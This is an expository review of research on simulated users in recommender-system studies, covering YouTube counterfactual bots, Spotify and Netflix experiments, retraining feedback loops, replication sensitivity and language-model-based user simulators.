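A simulated user that picks at random has no tastes, so we can't use it to work out what a real person would have consumed without the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, raise this problem about earlier studies in which bots or volunteers followed YouTube's recommendations by rule. Even if following the rule leads to very partisan videos, a real person who watched them might have found equally partisan ones without the recommender, in which case it made no difference.

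To solve this, they made bots copy real people. They took the viewing histories of 125 users from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. Four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos from a user's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations instead: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

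On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the user's history. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Twenty such videos would widen it by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

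Hosseinmardi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a popularity score based on views, likes and comments, and found no consistent effect in either direction. This fits the suspicion that recommendations look very popular compared with a randomly drawn item but not compared with what people ordinarily watch. The two studies are only loosely comparable, since they score popularity differently and may concern quite different systems.

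The bots compare relying entirely on recommendations with using YouTube as each real user did. They don't show what people would watch without a recommender, either, because the real users had YouTube's recommendations in front of them all along and the panel data don't show which videos they found that way. The results also cover only desktop viewing on YouTube in early 2023, with months of viewing compressed into two or three days.

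Companies can run randomized experiments on their own users, which rules out taste as the explanation for any difference between the groups. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) reports an experiment at Spotify in which some users received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while others received podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalization changed what real people consumed. It reduced the average diversity of an individual's podcast listening by 11.51% and raised the diversity across all users by 5.96%.

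A more recent study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), uses a model of viewing behaviour on Netflix to estimate the effects of replacing its recommender. Engagement would fall by 4% with matrix factorization and by 12% with recommendations based on popularity, and both would make consumption much less diverse. With Netflix's own recommender, showing a title to receptive viewers mattered seven times as much as merely showing it in explaining why some titles were watched more than others. With matrix factorization, the two mattered about equally.

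That result shows a limit of simulating users without preferences. Because these users are equally receptive to everything, the simulation captures the effect of exposure but not the effect of matching titles to people. If Netflix is typical, matching has the larger effect. The result also suggests that "cause or reflect" is a poor pair of alternatives, because a recommender can cause someone to watch a film by correctly guessing their taste.

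*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix field experiment that did not need a model of viewers. A control group kept the old recommender while other users received improvements made in 2025, none of which targeted titles by popularity. This design measures how real people respond to a better recommender, but not how they would behave without one.

The best defence of the simpler method is that researchers can use it to answer a narrower question, including for users who are hard to find. The panel behind the YouTube study had 87,988 members, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 17 histories in the group with the heaviest far-right viewing. Yao and colleagues could simulate as many extreme users as they wanted.

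### When the model keeps learning

Fixed parameters suit a short run of choices but leave out retraining feedback, which builds up over months.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* covers that longer period. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, retraining the recommender after each month. They tested eight recommenders and varied how often users chose from the recommendations, from never to always. The rest of the time, users chose for themselves.

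The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption. On Amazon, consumption usually became more concentrated as users relied more on recommendations. The most extreme case was the SpectralCF model, where the coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

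How much of this comes from retraining? Possibly not much. Before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations on Amazon covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 of 1,448 items. If all consumption were spread evenly over 25 items, the Gini coefficient would be

1 − 25 / 1,448 ≈ 0.98

without any retraining at all. The two other models with sharp increases in concentration also had very low coverage at the start, 4.1% and 7.5%, while each of the remaining five covered at least 39%. Barlacchi and colleagues did not run the same simulation with retraining turned off, so their results can't separate a narrow model from a feedback loop.

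They also found that each individual's consumption became less diverse over time with every recommender, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But the decline was similar at every level of reliance on recommendations they tested, including zero. If users who never take a recommendation lose diversity at about the same rate as users who always do, the likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps steering users back to their own favourites.

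So the objection about retraining is sound in principle, but this study is weaker evidence for it than readers might think from its headline numbers. The earlier simulations by Mansoury and colleagues and by Zhu, He and colleagues are more directly relevant, because they tracked popularity bias itself while retraining the model.

The Amazon results also don't contradict those of Yao and colleagues. The Amazon study is a simulation too, and it measures something different. If a thousand users each watched a different video at the 83rd popularity percentile, the average percentile would be 83 and concentration would be very low. If they all watched the same one of those videos, the average would still be 83, but concentration would be extreme.

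### A conclusion that turned on one line of code

In 2018, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt published an influential simulation testing whether recommenders make users more alike. They compared several algorithms with an ideal recommender based on users' true tastes. To measure similarity, they took pairs of similar users, divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed, and averaged the results.

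When Winecoff and colleagues replicated the simulation, they at first paired users by their true tastes, whereas the original paired users whom the algorithm represented as similar. Both versions are reasonable, and they differ by one line of code among hundreds. With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, but matrix factorization and a content-based recommender made them less alike when users were paired by true tastes.

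A small example shows how this can happen. Mia, Tom and Lea each watch five films, and Mia's tastes are closest to Tom's. Under the ideal recommender, Mia and Tom share three of the seven different films they watch between them, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Under matrix factorization they share only two, so their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. But the algorithm wrongly treats Lea as the user most similar to Mia, and those two share four films, an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Compared with the ideal, matrix factorization therefore makes users less alike if Mia is paired with Tom and more alike if she is paired with Lea.

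Studies also differ in how they define "filter bubbles", in which users see an ever narrower range of content. Winecoff and colleagues compare four simulation studies of them. Two attribute filter bubbles to the algorithm and two mainly to users' own behaviour, but some measure whether one person's choices narrow and others whether different people's choices converge. One of the four, by Aridor and colleagues, measured both and found that recommendations kept each user's choices from narrowing but made different users' choices more alike. Holtz found the reverse on Spotify. Both results could hold, because Holtz compared personalized recommendations with recommendations of popular content, while Aridor and colleagues compared having recommendations with having none.

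Simulation can still be useful. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, defends it as a way to study worlds that differ in only one respect, which real data almost never allow. He suggests rerunning the simulation under different assumptions. A result deserves more confidence if it holds across plausible assumptions, and should be treated as highly tentative if a modest change shifts it a lot.

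The production experiment's final popularity for users without preferences is fairly solid, because it barely changed with the choice rule or the seed. The size of the first jump is tentative because it depended on the seed. The film experiment is harder to judge because Yao and colleagues used only one dataset and one popularity scale for it.

### Users who resemble nobody

Yao and colleagues simulate users who pick at random from every slate and like everything, which no real person does. They reply that these users are probes, meant to reveal experiences that are "unlikely, but still possible". Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, add that ordinary accuracy tests also simulate a user, but leave the assumptions about that user unstated. A written rule for how the simulated user behaves at least makes those assumptions explicit.

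Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two uses of simulation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to predict what a proposed dam would do. That model had to be realistic, so the Corps calibrated its pumps with measurements from the real bay. Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods hardly resembles a city, but it shows that a simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation. The 2021 study uses simulated users in Schelling's way. They can show that a recommender is able to produce an effect, but not how often it happens to real people. Items became more popular over time for 41% of the study's random users, but this doesn't estimate the share of real users who would see the same change.

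Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested how well simple rules describe people's choices. They simulated two years of film choices for 2,461 MovieLens users, month by month, and compared them with those users' actual ratings. Even the best combination of rule and recommender matched at least one real choice in only about 4% of months, partly because each user picked around two films from a catalogue of 13,814. They also compared the genres of the simulated and real choices. A rule that strongly favours the top of the list was most often the best fit, but for at most 26% of users. Taking the top items was best for 3% to 10%, and picking at random for 2% to 4%. These results are a good reason not to treat simulated users of this kind as forecasts.

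A model trained on data from real people may behave oddly when it receives a history no person would produce. Yao and colleagues respond in a footnote that their production network predicts what a user will choose next, so the items it offers should form realistic sequences. This is more reassuring for a simulated user who picks at random from ten plausible items than for one who picks the least popular of the ten fifty times in a row.

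Language models may make simulated users more lifelike. In Bougie and Watanabe (2025), *SimUSER*, each simulated user has an age, an occupation and a personality inferred from a real person's history, along with a memory of earlier recommendations. Given 20 films, half of which the real person had watched, the simulated users correctly sorted the watched from the unwatched 79% of the time. When the person had watched only one film in ten, they identified just 35% of the watched films. SimUSER was also compared with 55 past experiments on food recommendations with real users, and it predicted the number of pages people visited better than two earlier simulators did. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the simulated users for "human-likeness", so those scores are weak evidence that they resemble people.

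Simulated users of this kind also tend to be too agreeable. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), they accept most film suggestions regardless of their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. Bougie and Watanabe try to correct for this by telling some simulated users to be picky. The bias is a particular problem for research on recommender effects, because a simulated user who accepts almost anything makes the recommender look more influential than it is.

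Language models can simulate users whose tastes change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated about 24,000 shoppers on two Amazon datasets over 15 rounds. In each round, a shopper chose one of five recommended products, and the researchers then retrained the recommender. Every five rounds, a language model rewrote the shopper's profile based on the shopper's choices. Recommendations became more concentrated for all four recommenders on both datasets. On the toys dataset, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 to 0.907 for one older design, but only from 0.903 to 0.916 for a newer one that generates its recommendations as sequences of codes.

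Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated shoppers against real behaviour on the same datasets, and they ran each configuration once. They warn against treating the effect sizes as estimates of real-world effects and present the results as comparisons between models, but a single run per configuration is slightly weak evidence even for those comparisons. When a simulated shopper's taste shifts, the shift reflects a language model's predictions about people, which may not match how people's tastes change.

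The most convincing check is to predict the outcome of a live test. Mladenov, Pine and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, did this at Google for the questions that YouTube Music asks new users about their tastes. They connected simulated users to the production system and found that the simulations reliably predicted live performance, sometimes better than live experiments did. These simulated users were models of real behaviour built for that one task, so the result doesn't show that simple probes would predict as well. But it does show that a company with a production recommender can compare simulated results with live ones, and Yao and colleagues report no such comparison.

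### What the 2021 experiments leave out

Yao and colleagues tracked only popularity, which is not a proxy for other attributes. In the YouTube study, following recommendations changed how partisan the videos were but had no consistent effect on how popular they were.

The simulated users' fixed tastes make them useful for probing a recommender, but they can't show whether people come to like what they keep seeing, which is one of the main worries about recommenders. In the food app, the simulation could detect the system offering more and more dessert, but not a user starting to like dessert more as a result.

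A claim about health or politics would also need evidence that real users' consumption shifts as the simulated users' did, and that this shift affects the health or political outcome.

Outsiders also cannot repeat the production experiment, because the system is unnamed and its model and data are private. Yao and colleagues don't report how many simulated users they ran through it, so it is hard to judge how precise the averages are. The film experiment uses public data, but anyone rebuilding it would have to guess the size of the slate and the length of the lists that describe users and films. Winecoff and colleagues needed months of trial and error to replicate two simulations, even with very detailed descriptions of the methods.
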